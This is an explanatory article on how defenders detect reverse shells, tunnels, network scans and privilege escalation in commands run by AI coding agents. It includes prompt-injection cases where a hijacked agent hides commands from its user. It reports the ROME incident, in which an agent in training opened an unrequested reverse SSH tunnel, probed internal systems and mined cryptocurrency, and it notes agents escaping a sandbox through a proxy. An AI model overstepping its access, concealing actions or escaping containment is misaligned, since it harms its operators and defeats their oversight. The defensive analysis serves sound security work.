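# Reverse shells, network reconnaissance and privilege escalation in commands run by AI agents

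## How AI agents run shell commands, and which three kinds are watched for

An AI agent is a large language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as programs that read files, search the web or edit documents. Many agents also have a shell, the text interface for running programs on Linux, macOS and similar systems. With a shell, an agent can install a library, run a test suite or restart a server. Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI are well-known examples. They run on developers' laptops and on the servers that build and test a company's software.

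Defenders look for three kinds of command in particular: those that open a remote shell, those that scan a network or record its traffic, and those that gain higher privileges on a machine. Intruders rely on all three, but so do system administrators, who routinely log in to remote machines, look for open network services and install software. Security teams call such commands dual-use, and this overlap causes most of the difficulty in judging what an agent has done.

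### From a request to a running process

Suppose a developer asks an AI agent why a web server fails to start. The harness, the program around the model, sends the request to the model along with a description of the available tools. The model has no direct access to the machine. It produces text, some of which may form a tool call, a structured record with the name of a tool and its arguments. Here the tool is the shell, and the argument is a one-line command that would print the end of the server's log.

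Before the command runs, the harness compares that line with its permission rules, which may allow it, block it or require the user's approval. A command guard, which is a separate check on the command's text, can also run at this point. Manual approval is the most common arrangement, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. A known weakness is that people who face many requests may start to approve them without reading them.

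If the line passes, the harness starts a shell and gives it the line. The shell finds the program the line names, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, creates a process for it. A process is a running program with its own memory and ID number. Starting one on Linux usually takes two system calls, which are requests from a program to the kernel. The first copies the shell, and the second, execve, replaces the copy's contents with the new program. The shell is then the parent process and the log reader is its child. The chain runs from the log reader back through the shell and the harness to the developer's terminal, and defenders call it the process lineage.

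The harness collects the output and sends it back to the model, whose next text may contain another tool call. The loop stops when the model produces a final answer.

For *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, Hernández and Lo Prete (2026) of Sysdig, which sells monitoring software, logged the system calls of the three agents named above. In one captured session, the agent went through the loop five times in ten seconds, each time starting a new shell that ran one command and exited. The developer saw a single response, but the log held 64 execve events, several outbound connections and a process tree several levels deep. The 64 events amount to roughly a dozen program starts per command, though some may have come from the harness itself.

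The difference between five and 64 affects where a check can work. A harness can inspect a tool call and its arguments, but NVIDIA points out that it cannot observe or control a subprocess once that subprocess is running. A permitted test script may start programs that the rules would have blocked by name. Operating-system controls and runtime monitors, which observe system calls, processes and connections during execution, also cover those programs.

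### Whose rights the command has

The kernel gives every process a user ID, a number that stands for an account on the machine. A child process normally inherits its parent's ID, so the developer's ID passes from the terminal to the harness, then to the shell, and then to the log reader. An agent's command can therefore read, change or delete whatever the developer can, including saved passwords and access keys in the home directory. Hernández and Lo Prete found that the agents they examined typically run this way, limited only by their own safety controls.

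Root, with user ID 0, is the administrator account on Unix-like systems, and the kernel exempts it from most permission checks. A developer's agent does not usually run as root, so those checks protect the rest of the system from the agent's mistakes.

Some organisations run the agent in a container, a group of processes that has its own file system, process list and network but shares the host machine's kernel. If the container's settings keep it separate from the host, even an agent with root access inside the container can do little outside it. A flaw in the shared kernel can undo this separation, so NVIDIA recommends virtual machines or similar technology that gives the agent's sandbox its own kernel.

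Anyone who can steer the agent can also use the user's rights. The model receives command output, web pages and source files as text, through the same channel as the user's request. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in such content, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The Center for Internet Security (CIS, 2026) attributes the problem to a basic limitation of current models, which cannot reliably tell legitimate instructions from malicious ones. The attacker needs no account on the machine. According to Hernández and Lo Prete, a comment in a code file can be enough.

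### How a process reaches the network

A process refers to its open files and connections by small numbers called file descriptors. By convention, 0 is standard input, which the program reads from; 1 is standard output, where it writes its results; and 2 is for error messages. When a person runs a command at a terminal, these connect to the keyboard and screen. When an agent runs one, the output usually goes to a pipe that the harness reads. Most programs work the same way in either case.

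A descriptor can also lead to a socket, which is one end of a network connection. If a shell's standard input leads to a socket, the shell treats whatever arrives over that connection as if it had been typed at the keyboard.

Each connection also uses a port, a number that identifies which program on a machine should receive the traffic. Web servers, for instance, commonly listen on port 443. A firewall allows or blocks traffic based on its address, port and direction. Firewalls are commonly set to block most connections from outside but let machines inside connect outward with few restrictions.

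### What each pattern gives to whoever directs it

*Remote control.* MITRE's *Reverse Shell* describes a technique in which the adversary listens and the victim's machine opens the connection, whereas in an ordinary remote login the user's client connects to a machine that is listening for it. Because the victim's connection is outbound, a firewall that only refuses incoming traffic does not stop it. The person at the far end gets a working shell with the rights of the process that opened the connection, and can keep typing commands without any further tool call from the model. A reverse shell requires no new software on the victim's machine. *Robust Synthetic Data-Driven Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells* (2024) classes it among "living-off-the-land" tactics, which misuse legitimate tools and blend in with a system's normal activity. A reverse tunnel is a related technique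 that uses an outbound connection to let a remote machine reach services behind the firewall.

Port scans and packet capture both gather information about a network. A port scan makes a series of connection attempts and records which hosts and services respond. MITRE's *Network Service Scanning* explains that a scan classifies ports as open, closed or filtered by a firewall. This does not identify the service behind a port, but the port number is often enough for a good guess. Packet capture records the traffic that passes through a network interface. It can show which machines communicate and, if the traffic is unencrypted, what they send, including passwords.

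Privilege escalation means gaining rights on a system beyond those the process was given. Some methods use features that the system needs for normal work. A program normally runs with the rights of the user who starts it, but MITRE notes that a program whose file has the setuid permission runs with the rights of the file's owner, which is often root. With the sudo command, an administrator can let chosen users run some or all commands as root. Whoever gains root can read other users' files, replace system programs and, on many machines, turn off the monitoring.

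Each of these has limits on its own. A reverse shell under an ordinary account reaches only what that account can reach. A list of open ports is of little use to someone with no foothold in the network, and root on a disposable, isolated machine endangers little else. Together they make up much of an intrusion. According to NVIDIA, an attacker with a remote shell can probe the machine's controls directly and then try to escape the sandbox or move on to other machines. MITRE notes that adversaries can often enter and explore a network without special privileges but often need higher ones to reach their objectives. Privilege escalation can also come before reconnaissance, since capturing all the traffic on a Linux interface normally takes root or a specific grant of that right.

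Attackers who used AI on purpose provide some evidence for looking at the sequence. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classifies the techniques of people whose accounts Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, and IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports the figures. Of 832 accounts, 560 had used AI to prepare an attack, for example by writing malware, and only 54 had used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine deeper into a network. The number of techniques a person used was a poor guide to skill, since the least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. The stage of the attack at which a person used AI was often a better guide to the risk. The sample includes only cases with enough detail to assess, and a person who attacks with an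 agent differs from a user whose agent has been hijacked. Still, the finding is evidence against judging risk by simply adding up suspicious commands.

### The same patterns in MITRE's catalogues

Defenders need common names for these actions, and most take them from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that is based on observed attacks and maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK calls each method a technique and groups techniques by the goal they serve, called a tactic, such as Discovery or Privilege Escalation. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise systems in version 20, current since 13 October 2026. ATLAS is MITRE's counterpart for attacks on and through AI systems, and its identifiers begin with AML.

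| Pattern | Identifier | MITRE's name for it |
|---|---|---|
| Commands run through a shell, remote shells included | ATT&CK T1059 | Command and Scripting Interpreter |
| Reverse shell | ATLAS AML.T0072 | Reverse Shell |
| Port scan | ATT&CK T1046 | Network Service Discovery |
| Packet capture | ATT&CK T1040 | Network Sniffing |
| Higher rights through a file permission | ATT&CK T1548.001 | Setuid and Setgid |
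| Higher rights through sudo | ATT&CK T1548.003 | Sudo and Sudo Caching |
| Agent as a control channel | ATLAS AML.T0108 | AI Agent |

T1059 is by far the broadest of these. The security company Elastic assigns it to reverse shells in its detection rules, for example in *Potential Reverse Shell Activity via Terminal*, but almost everything an agent does in a shell would also fit, even listing a directory. An alert labelled only T1059 is therefore not very informative. T1046 is narrower, and the current revision of its MITRE page, *Network Service Discovery* (2017), lists a campaign in which an adversary used Claude Code to map internal services.

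AML.T0108 covers a case with no close equivalent among the older techniques. Agents can already run shell commands and reach the internet, so an adversary may use the agent itself as the means of control. MITRE's *AI Agent* describes an adversary who changes the agent's behaviour through prompt injection and relies on the agent's tools to fetch and execute further commands. The adversary may also instruct the agent not to tell the user about these commands. This does not require a shell with its input connected to a remote socket, so a detector that looks only for that connection would miss the attack.

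The catalogues are still changing. ATT&CK now has entries for indirect prompt injection (T1698) and direct prompt injection (T1699). Both are under Execution in the version 20 matrix, which Rees reproduces in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*. Detection rules from before April 2026 may list T1548 under Defense Evasion, a tactic that MITRE has since split in two.

### What a match establishes, and how to count errors

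A match with one of these patterns identifies an action but does not establish intent. T1046 fits both an intruder's scan and a scan by an administrator checking which office printers still accept connections. Hernández and Lo Prete therefore wrote their detection rules to raise an alert when an agent does something the machine's owner has ruled out, without trying to interpret its intent. Agents call for extra caution because their behaviour depends on a prompt that changes with every task, whereas a conventional program's code limits its behaviour, so a departure from its habits stands out. In Hernández and Lo Prete's view, this makes an agent more like a person at a keyboard than like ordinary software.

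Detectors miss some dangerous commands and flag some harmless ones, and three measures describe these mistakes. Suppose an agent runs 1,010 commands, of which 10 are dangerous and 1,000 harmless. A detector flags 28 of them, 8 dangerous and 20 harmless.

- Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of dangerous commands that the detector catches: 8 of 10, or 80 per cent.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless commands that it flags: 20 of 1,000, or 2 per cent.
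- Precision is the share of flagged commands that are in fact dangerous: 8 of 28, or about 29 per cent.

Most of the alerts in this example concern harmless commands, even though the false-positive rate is only 2 per cent. All three figures also depend on how someone has sorted the commands into dangerous and harmless, which is a matter of judgement for dual-use commands. If a company has hired a tester to open a reverse shell on its own server, one evaluator may label the command dangerous because of what it does, and another may label it harmless because the company authorised it. The same alert then counts as a success in the first evaluation and as a false positive in the second.

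## Remote shells and reverse tunnels

A remote shell lets someone at one machine run commands on another. Administrators do this every day, mostly through SSH (Secure Shell), a protocol that encrypts the connection and checks the identity of both sides. Bind shells and reverse shells can give the same kind of control without a login. In a bind shell the controlled machine waits for the controller to connect, while in a reverse shell it connects to the controller's machine.

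### Which machine opens the connection

In an ordinary SSH login, the user's client connects to a server program that the remote machine's administrator has set up to listen on a port, usually 22. The two sides agree on encryption keys, and the user logs in with a password or a cryptographic key. *The Secure Shell (SSH) Connection Protocol* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) specifies the steps after login. The client opens a session, defined as the remote execution of a program, and may request a pseudo-terminal, a software stand-in for a screen and keyboard. It then asks the server to start the user's default shell or run a single command, and the input and output travel through the encrypted connection. The server normally logs the account, the time and the address the user connected from.

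A bind shell is named after the system call that attaches a socket to a port. A program on the controlled machine creates a socket, binds it to a port and listens. When someone connects, the program attaches a shell to the new connection. Simple versions don't require a password, so anyone who finds the port can use the shell.

For this to work, outside traffic has to reach the port, and many firewalls block it. Home and office machines also tend to share one public address through a router, and the router has no record of which machine should receive a connection started from outside.

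A reverse shell avoids both obstacles because the controlled machine connects to a remote machine that is already listening. Most modern firewalls keep a table of the connections that inside machines have opened and let packets on those connections pass in both directions. Shared-address routers keep a similar table. The remote party's commands thus enter the network as replies on a connection that the firewall has already accepted. In the firewall's table, that connection looks much like one from a browser or a package installer.

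### A reverse shell as a series of system events

*A Planning Approach to Monitoring Computer Programs' Behavior* (Cukier, Brafman and colleagues, 2017) breaks a reverse shell into steps that appear in a log of system calls. A process creates a socket, connects it to the remote machine and duplicates the socket's descriptor onto standard input and standard output. It then calls execve to replace its program with a shell. Open descriptors normally survive that call, so the shell starts with its input and output connected to the remote machine.

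Each step leaves something for a defender to see, though most of the traces also occur in ordinary work.

| Event | What a defender can record | Where else it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| A process creates a socket | The system call, with the process and user ID | Almost any program that uses a network |
| It connects to a remote machine | Destination address, port and time | Downloads, package installs, calls to web services |
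| It redirects standard input and output | The duplicating calls, and afterwards a process whose descriptors 0 and 1 lead to a socket | Some network services that start one process per connection |
| It starts a shell | An execve event with the program's path, arguments and parent | Every shell command that an agent runs |
| Commands arrive and run | Traffic in both directions, and a child process for most commands | Any interactive remote session |

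A firewall log usually records the connection but not the process that made it, so a defender needs logs from the machine itself to identify the program.

Some signs of a reverse shell are weaker evidence on a machine that runs an agent. A web server starting a shell is suspicious, but an agent's harness starts shells routinely. A basic reverse shell has no pseudo-terminal, which would be unusual in a person's interactive shell, but an agent's shell often has none either because the harness reads its output through a pipe. Standard input and output redirected to a network socket are a more specific sign, and some runtime monitors check for this directly.

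The last event is the hardest to reconstruct. The harness log contains the tool call that started the shell but none of the commands the remote party typed afterwards. If the call only ran a script, the log may hold little more than the script's name. The machine's process log covers more, but it omits commands that the shell carries out without starting a new process, such as changing directory. A recording of the network traffic would show the typed text if the connection was unencrypted, but otherwise only the addresses, the timing and the amount of data.

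The steps can also come in different orders, so Cukier and colleagues had their system track the state that the calls produce. The system records whether each descriptor is open, whether it is a socket and whether it is connected. It reports a remote shell when a process starts a shell while one connected socket serves as both standard input and standard output. The paper lists five sequences of calls that look quite different but all end in this state, and a rule that matched one exact sequence would catch only one of them.

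This part of the paper is a worked example. The paper's measurements use complete system-call traces from a mail service, analysed after the fact. Its model assumes a single process with a single thread, but one agent command often starts several processes. The paper makes a good case for checking the end state, but it does not measure how well such a check would perform on a developer's machine.

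### How a reverse tunnel differs

A reverse tunnel also begins with an outbound connection. It then carries traffic for other programs and need not start a shell at all. SSH has the feature built in, as remote port forwarding, and Ylonen and Lonvick set out the exchange:

1. The client, on a machine behind the firewall, connects to an SSH server outside and asks it to listen on a certain port.
2. Someone connects to that port on the server.
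3. The server opens a channel back to the client through the existing SSH connection.
4. The client passes the traffic on to a service that it can reach on its own side.

The standard requires the client to reject such a channel unless it has asked for forwarding on that port. Apache MINA's *tcpip forwarding*, a page about an open-source SSH library, describes remote forwarding as largely the reverse of local forwarding, in which the client listens.

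Suppose a test database accepts connections only from the office machine it runs on. An agent on that machine opens a reverse tunnel to a rented server, and a person elsewhere connects to the server's port and queries the database. The database log shows a connection from the office machine, and the office firewall shows one long SSH connection to the rented server. Neither record contains the person's address. The rented server may have logged it, but the office's defenders may not have access to that log.

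In its first request, the client can also ask the server to accept tunnel connections either only from programs on the server itself or on all of the server's network addresses. If the server accepts them on all addresses, anyone who can reach it can try to connect to the port, and the database's password may be the only protection left.

A tunnel can still lead to a shell if it forwards traffic to the SSH server on the machine behind the firewall, because a remote person with valid credentials can then log in through it. The SSH server logs the login, again with a local address as its source. Under the SSH standard, closing a shell session does not necessarily close connections forwarded over the same SSH connection, so an administrator who ends a suspicious session should check that the underlying connection has ended too.

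### Legitimate tools that work the same way

Developers often write code on a laptop and run it on a more powerful machine. Their integrated development environment (IDE), the program they use to write and test code, may connect the two with a tunnel. MITRE D3FEND's *IDE Tunneling* describes these tunneling tools as combining SSH, port forwarding, file sharing and debugging in one secure connection. According to the same entry, an adversary can use them to control a machine while blending in with normal development.

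An attacker's tunnel and an engineer's leave similar traces. MITRE ATT&CK's *IDE Tunneling Detection via Process, File, and Network Behaviors* (2025) lists a new process, new files and an outbound connection to the tunnel provider's domains, all of which an engineer's own tunnel would also produce. Elastic's detection rule *Attempt to Establish VScode Remote Tunnel* flags the start of such a tunnel on Windows. Because the traces are so similar, much of the protection has to come from deciding in advance who may open a tunnel. The mitigations in MITRE ATT&CK's *Remote Access Tools* (2025) include requiring users to log in and turning the feature off where nobody needs it.

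Some agent products now include remote access. Anthropic's *Continue local sessions from any device with Remote Control* describes a feature that lets a user continue a Claude Code session running on a laptop from a phone or browser. The laptop makes outbound requests and opens no listening port, so the connection runs in the same direction as a reverse shell's. On Team and Enterprise plans, the feature is off until an administrator enables it. Anthropic's *SSH remote sessions in Claude Desktop on 3P* describes running the agent on a second machine, which the user reaches by ordinary SSH login. A list of allowed hosts enables this feature.

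Support technicians also depend on outbound connections, because a customer's laptop at home rarely has its own public address. The laptop connects to the support company's server, and the technician reaches the laptop through that server. Ideally the customer has asked for help, can watch what happens on the screen and can end the session.

Other tunnels expose a local web server. A developer may want to show a client an unfinished site, or to receive test messages from a payment service that can only send them to a public address. The tunnel forwards a single port and gives no shell, so it exposes much less than a reverse shell would. But it puts a program on the internet that the developer may have written only for local use, perhaps with no login and with detailed error pages.

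These tools differ from an intruder's mainly in who controls the far end of the connection and whether the machine's owner agreed to it. A log of system calls doesn't include this information, but a defender can often find it elsewhere, for example in a list of approved tunnel accounts or in the user's request to the agent.

### The ROME incident

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on the open-source agent model ROME, describes an incident involving a reverse tunnel. The Alibaba-affiliated research team behind the report, which signs itself the ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team, says nobody had asked for the tunnel. The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning. ROME attempted tasks by calling tools and running code, a program scored the attempts, and the training software adjusted the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each task ran in a sandbox, and the sandbox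 software could restrict each sandbox's network access separately.

The first sign of trouble came from outside the training system early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of security-policy violations from the team's training servers. The alerts were severe and included attempts to probe or access resources on the internal network, as well as traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

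The team first treated the violations as a conventional security incident, possibly caused by misconfigured outbound network rules or an intruder. But the violations kept recurring at irregular times across several training runs.

The researchers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their system records and training logs. The unusual outbound traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and executing code. In the model logs for those episodes, they found that the agent had started the tool calls and code that led to the network activity. The team reports that this activity was neither requested in the task prompts nor required for the tasks.

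In the instance the team calls most striking, the agent opened and used a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an external address. The researchers also found that it had mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors the team had provided for its work. This took computing power away from training and raised costs.

Afterwards the team collected the logs from its whole dataset and sorted the problems into three groups: safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness. It then assembled scenarios for each group and built a red-teaming system that inserts hazards into ordinary tasks. In one example, a code-editing task encourages the agent to change protected system files as a shortcut. The hazards could come through the prompt, files in a code repository or the tools. The team also produced sample solutions without such behaviour for later training. Axios' *This AI agent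 freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the researchers also tightened the model's restrictions, but the team's account of its response describes only changes to data and training.

That account lacks the commands, log excerpts and dates an outside investigator would want, and it does not give the number of episodes. It does not identify the external address, what passed through the tunnel, or who would have received the mined coins. It also leaves unclear whether the agent broke through a restriction in the sandbox or found that the rules allowed the connection. Axios asked the team and Alibaba for comment and got no immediate reply.

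The alerts and tool calls come from separate records, so the match between them is reasonably good evidence that the agent's actions caused the traffic. The evidence about the reason for those actions is much weaker. The team calls the events "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning, which suggests that they served some other goal. The team's account of the incident doesn't support this with the model's reasoning before it opened the tunnel or a comparison of scores with and without the mining. It also doesn't describe a search of the task files for planted instructions, although the later red-teaming treats such files as a possible route of attack.

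Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* went further, explaining the mining as a way for the agent to achieve a high score. It also calls the trigger unclear and suggests that ROME's training data may have contained material on mining. The published details don't establish which explanation, if either, is right.

### Rules for outbound connections, and their limit

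A reverse shell or tunnel must first make an outbound connection. If a firewall or the operating system blocks that connection, the remote party has no channel for sending commands. Drawing on its AI Red Team's experience, NVIDIA therefore lists control of outbound traffic among its mandatory measures for coding agents. NVIDIA says this measure prevents a remote shell unless the attacker has an additional exploit.

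Under the guidance, a process in the sandbox should not open a network connection without manual approval, except to destinations on a narrow allowlist. An organisation can enforce the list by address, by port or through an HTTP proxy, which forwards web requests and can refuse those to unlisted sites. The choice matters because if a rule allows connections to any address on a common port, the remote party can listen on that port.

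NVIDIA also recommends sending DNS lookups, which translate names like example.com into numerical addresses, only to trusted servers, because a lookup can itself carry data out. Users should approve each connection outside the allowlist separately, rather than give one approval that covers all later connections. Organizations should also keep a list of forbidden destinations that individual users cannot override.

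These restrictions slow daily work, because an agent that needs a new software library may have to stop and wait for the user. A carefully chosen allowlist reduces these interruptions.

In the ROME case, the team learned of the violations from Alibaba Cloud's firewall alerts, but the agent still established and used its tunnel. An alert alone does not block a connection, which may stay open while defenders investigate.

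GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) explains that even a strict allowlist has a weakness, because each permitted service has connections of its own. GitLab, which sells software-development tools, gives the example of a package proxy, a server that fetches software libraries from the internet for other machines. A sandbox may be able to reach only the proxy, but if a process inside the sandbox can make the proxy fetch any address, the sandbox has in effect gained the proxy's internet access. Agents in an OpenAI evaluation escaped this way in July 2026, using previously unknown flaws in the proxy.

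Development tunnels raise a similar problem without any software flaw. An organisation that allows connections to a tunnel provider's domains so that its engineers can work remotely may also allow a tunnel to a stranger's account with the same provider. The firewall rule permits both, so the organisation has to rely on the provider's login settings to tell them apart.

GitLab's remedies concern the permitted service more than the sandbox. The proxy should connect only to the package registries it serves and refuse requests that aren't needed to download libraries, such as calls to its administrative functions. Its normal traffic is mostly short connections and small downloads, so a connection that stays open or a large outbound transfer should trigger an alert. GitLab also advises treating any internal service that an untrusted program can reach as if it were exposed to the internet.

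## Port scanning and packet capture

A process can use either a port scan or a packet capture to find out what else is on its network. A scan has to send packets, so it leaves traces across the network, many of them failed connections. A capture doesn't have to send anything, and it leaves most of its traces on the machine where it runs.

### How a connection attempt reveals a service

Most scans use TCP, the protocol that carries SSH logins, most database queries and much web traffic. A client opens a TCP connection by sending a short packet called a SYN. *Port Scanning Techniques*, part of the manual for the widely used scanner Nmap, explains how to interpret the response. A SYN/ACK packet means a program is listening, so the port is open. A reset packet (RST) means nothing is listening, so the port is closed, but it also shows that a machine exists at that address. If nothing comes back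 after several tries, the scanner records the port as filtered.

A scan reveals least about a port when no reply comes back. A firewall may have discarded the packet, the address may belong to no machine, or the network may have lost the packet on the way. According to Nmap's *Port Scanning Basics*, the scanner has to retry in case congestion was the cause, which slows the scan dramatically. Silence is even harder to interpret with UDP, a simpler protocol with no opening exchange, because an open UDP port may also not reply.

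The result also depends on where the scan starts. A port that appears open from the same network may appear filtered from the internet. An agent on an office laptop is behind the office firewall, so its scan can find services that an outsider's scan would miss.

The simplest scan completes each connection, using the same system call as a web browser, and needs no special rights. Online notes on Nmap by rnemeth90 say that services log such connections. In a half-open scan, the scanner builds and sends the opening SYN packet itself, reads the reply and never completes the connection. The service may then have nothing to log, although a network monitor can still record the packets. On Linux, building packets this way requires an extra right, which packet capture also needs.

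### Many hosts, many ports, or only the local machine

Zeek, an open-source network monitor, can detect scans by counting failed connections. *How Attackers Learn Your Network Before They Attack It* (Sharma, 2026) describes Simple Scan, a Zeek add-on that sorts these failures by how many hosts and ports they involve. In an address scan, one source tries a single port, or a handful, on many hosts, perhaps to find every machine in an office that accepts SSH logins. In a port scan in the narrow sense, the source tries many ports on one host to list its services. Simple Scan labels a mixture of many hosts and many ports a random scan.

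Simple Scan raises an alert when a source has failed to connect to 25 different combinations of host and port. For sources inside the organisation's own network the default is 250, because internal machines produce more failed connections. The higher threshold normally applies to an agent's machine, so defenders may want to lower it for machines that run agents. File-sharing programs, monitoring systems and misconfigured load balancers also produce many failed connections, and the administrator has to write exceptions for them.

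A failed connection is much stronger evidence of scanning when no machine uses the address. Normal clients get their addresses from a name lookup, a link or a configuration file, so they have little reason to contact an unused one. After a source has tried three unused addresses, Simple Scan lowers its threshold from 25 failures to 10.

On Linux, a command that lists the machine's own connections reads tables that the kernel already keeps and, unlike a port scan, sends nothing to other machines. Developers use it to find out which program is using a port. The list may help an intruder, for example by showing the address of a database, but it covers only connections that this machine has open or is waiting to accept. A detector that treats the command as a scan will produce many false positives.

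### A sequential test for scanning

A fixed threshold is hard to set because a low one flags ordinary clients that try a few dead addresses, and a high one lets a scanner try many machines before it is flagged. Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, proposed weighing successful connections against failed ones. In traffic at two research laboratories, they found that normal clients mostly reached machines that answered, while scanners mostly did not because they were still probing to find out which machines existed.

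The test compares two hypotheses about a source: that it is normal (H₀) and that it is a scanner (H₁). It uses only first contacts, meaning the source's first connection attempt to each different host. Let θ₀ be the probability that a first contact succeeds if the source is normal, and θ₁ the probability if it is a scanner, with θ₀ greater than θ₁. If Y₁ to Yₙ are the outcomes of the first n contacts, the likelihood ratio is

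Λ = (Pr[Y₁ | H₁] / Pr[Y₁ | H₀]) × … × (Pr[Yₙ | H₁] / Pr[Yₙ | H₀])

The ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by θ₁/θ₀, which lowers it, and each failure multiplies it by (1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀), which raises it.

Whoever sets up the test chooses α, the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm, and β, the lowest acceptable probability of detection. These give the two thresholds:

upper threshold η₁ = β/α

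lower threshold η₀ = (1 − β)/(1 − α)

The test classifies the source as a scanner if the ratio reaches the upper threshold and as normal if it falls to the lower one. If the ratio is between the two, the test continues with the next first contact.

The thresholds come from the statistician Abraham Wald. Any series of outcomes that ends at the upper threshold is at least η₁ times as probable for a scanner as for a normal source. Added up over all such series, the detection probability is at least η₁ times the false-alarm probability. Since the detection probability cannot exceed 1, the false-alarm probability is at most 1/η₁, or α/β. With α at 0.01 and β at 0.99, that bound is about 0.0101, slightly above the chosen limit.

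Those settings put the upper threshold at 99 and the lower one at 1/99. Jung and colleagues assumed that first contacts succeed 80 per cent of the time for normal sources and 20 per cent of the time for scanners. A failure then multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and a success divides it by 4. Three straight failures bring the ratio to 64, which is inconclusive. A fourth brings it to 256, which passes 99. A success along the way cancels one failure, as in this series:

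| First contact | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | failure | failure | success | failure | failure | failure |
| Ratio afterwards | 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |

Four successes in a row bring the ratio to 1/256, which clears the source. With these settings, the test reaches a decision only when the numbers of successes and failures differ by four.

The error limits rest on the assumption that, for a given type of source, every first contact has the same chance of success, regardless of how the others turn out. Under that assumption, a normal source's first four contacts all fail only 0.16 per cent of the time. But real failures often come together. If an office loses its internet link, every new contact to an outside machine fails, and the ratio quickly passes the threshold. The test also treats each network address as one source, although several machines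 may share an address.

In recorded traffic from the larger laboratory, the test flagged scanners after they had contacted about four hosts on average, compared with about 14 for Snort, another monitor, and about 21 for the counting rule the laboratory used in Bro. The test's precision and recall were both about 96 per cent, while Bro had perfect precision but a recall of only 15 per cent.

The recall figures are less impressive than they look, because the test relies on the same property that defined most of the scanners. Of the 813 sources that the comparison treated as scanners, 692 were labelled that way only because at least 80 per cent of the hosts they tried had not accepted a connection. Jung and colleagues call their own argument nearly circular. The speed advantage over Bro is better supported, because it also holds for the 121 scanners that Bro had identified by its own rule.

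*New Sequential Methods for Detecting Portscanners* (2012) objects that the test's assumed success rates are somewhat arbitrary and that it can take unacceptably long to reach a decision in extreme cases. In *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011) re-examine the approach for networks where hosts and services come and go. Many development environments are like this, since containers may start and stop within minutes.

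### Applying the test to an agent's machine

Jung and colleagues studied outside machines connecting into a site. An agent's scan starts inside, as ROME's probes of internal resources did, often from a machine that has behaved normally for weeks. Schechter, Jung and Berger (2004), in *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, adapted the test to a similar problem, a computer that starts scanning after a worm infects it. Their version never lets the ratio fall below 1:

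new ratio = max(1, old ratio × multiplier for the latest outcome)

A morning of successful package downloads therefore does not offset a later scan. This version in effect starts a new test at every first contact, which creates more chances for false alarms, so Schechter and colleagues chose a much stricter α of 0.00005. They assumed success rates of 70 and 10 per cent, so each failure multiplies the ratio by 3. Ten straight failures bring it to 59,049, past the threshold of 19,800.

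A test of this method on two recordings of an internet provider's traffic raised 34 alarms and found 11 of the 12 machines identified as infected or scanning. Another 17 alarms came from file-sharing programs. The other six were false, apparently caused by mail servers retrying old messages and web servers that had stopped responding during an outage.

Suppose an agent starts a development server on another machine and tries to connect every second until the server is ready. Twenty refused connections to that one host count as a single first contact, or as none if the two machines have communicated before. With the 80 and 20 per cent settings, a detector that wrongly counted each retry as a new host would declare a scan after four seconds. If the server runs on the agent's own machine, the attempts never reach the network.

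Because the test counts only first contacts, it also misses a port scan of one host. Nmap tries 1,000 ports by default, but if they are all on one server, the test counts at most one first contact. Jung and colleagues deliberately left such scans out of their study. To detect them, a defender needs a separate count of the different ports on which a source has failed to connect to each host. Zeek's standard scan script keeps this count as well as a count of hosts. Retries to the same port add only one to the port count.

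An agent may also mix successful downloads with failed attempts to reach unknown machines, and the successes lower the ratio. Schechter and colleagues suggest testing each destination port separately, so that success with one service doesn't offset failures with another. A scan that starts from a list of machines known to answer may produce too few failures for either version of the test. *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms* (Jung, Milito and Paxson, 2008) instead uses the rate of connections to new destinations. This catches fast activity whether or not the connections succeed, but an agent installing software from many sites may also contact new machines quickly.

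A monitor also has to wait before it can count an unanswered attempt as a failure. Schechter and colleagues waited three seconds, long enough for a fast scanner to try thousands of hosts, so they also limited new contacts. Each machine started with ten credits, lost one for every first contact and gained two for every one that succeeded. When a machine had no credits left, the system blocked further first contacts, except for a small allowance that kept the machine from being cut off permanently after an outage.

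The assumed success rates are probably the weakest part of applying this method to agents. An agent that isn't scanning may still fail to connect because it guessed an address or took one from an outdated configuration file. The rates of 80 and 20 per cent come from traffic more than twenty years old, at sites with no such agents. A defender should measure how often agents' first contacts succeed in normal work before relying on the error limits.

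### What packet capture records

On Linux, a capture program typically opens a packet socket, which the Linux manual page *packet(7)* describes as a way to receive or send raw packets at the device driver level. The kernel passes incoming packets to this socket before its own network protocols process them. Other programs still receive their traffic as usual.

How much the program records depends on the interface and its place in the network. An interface normally passes on only packets addressed to its own machine or to a group that includes it. In promiscuous mode, it passes on everything that reaches it. But an office switch usually sends each packet only towards its destination, so even in this mode a laptop records mostly its own traffic. A router, or a server that carries traffic for many containers, receives far more. The loopback interface carries traffic between programs on the same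 machine. On a developer's computer, a test application may send its database password over this interface unencrypted.

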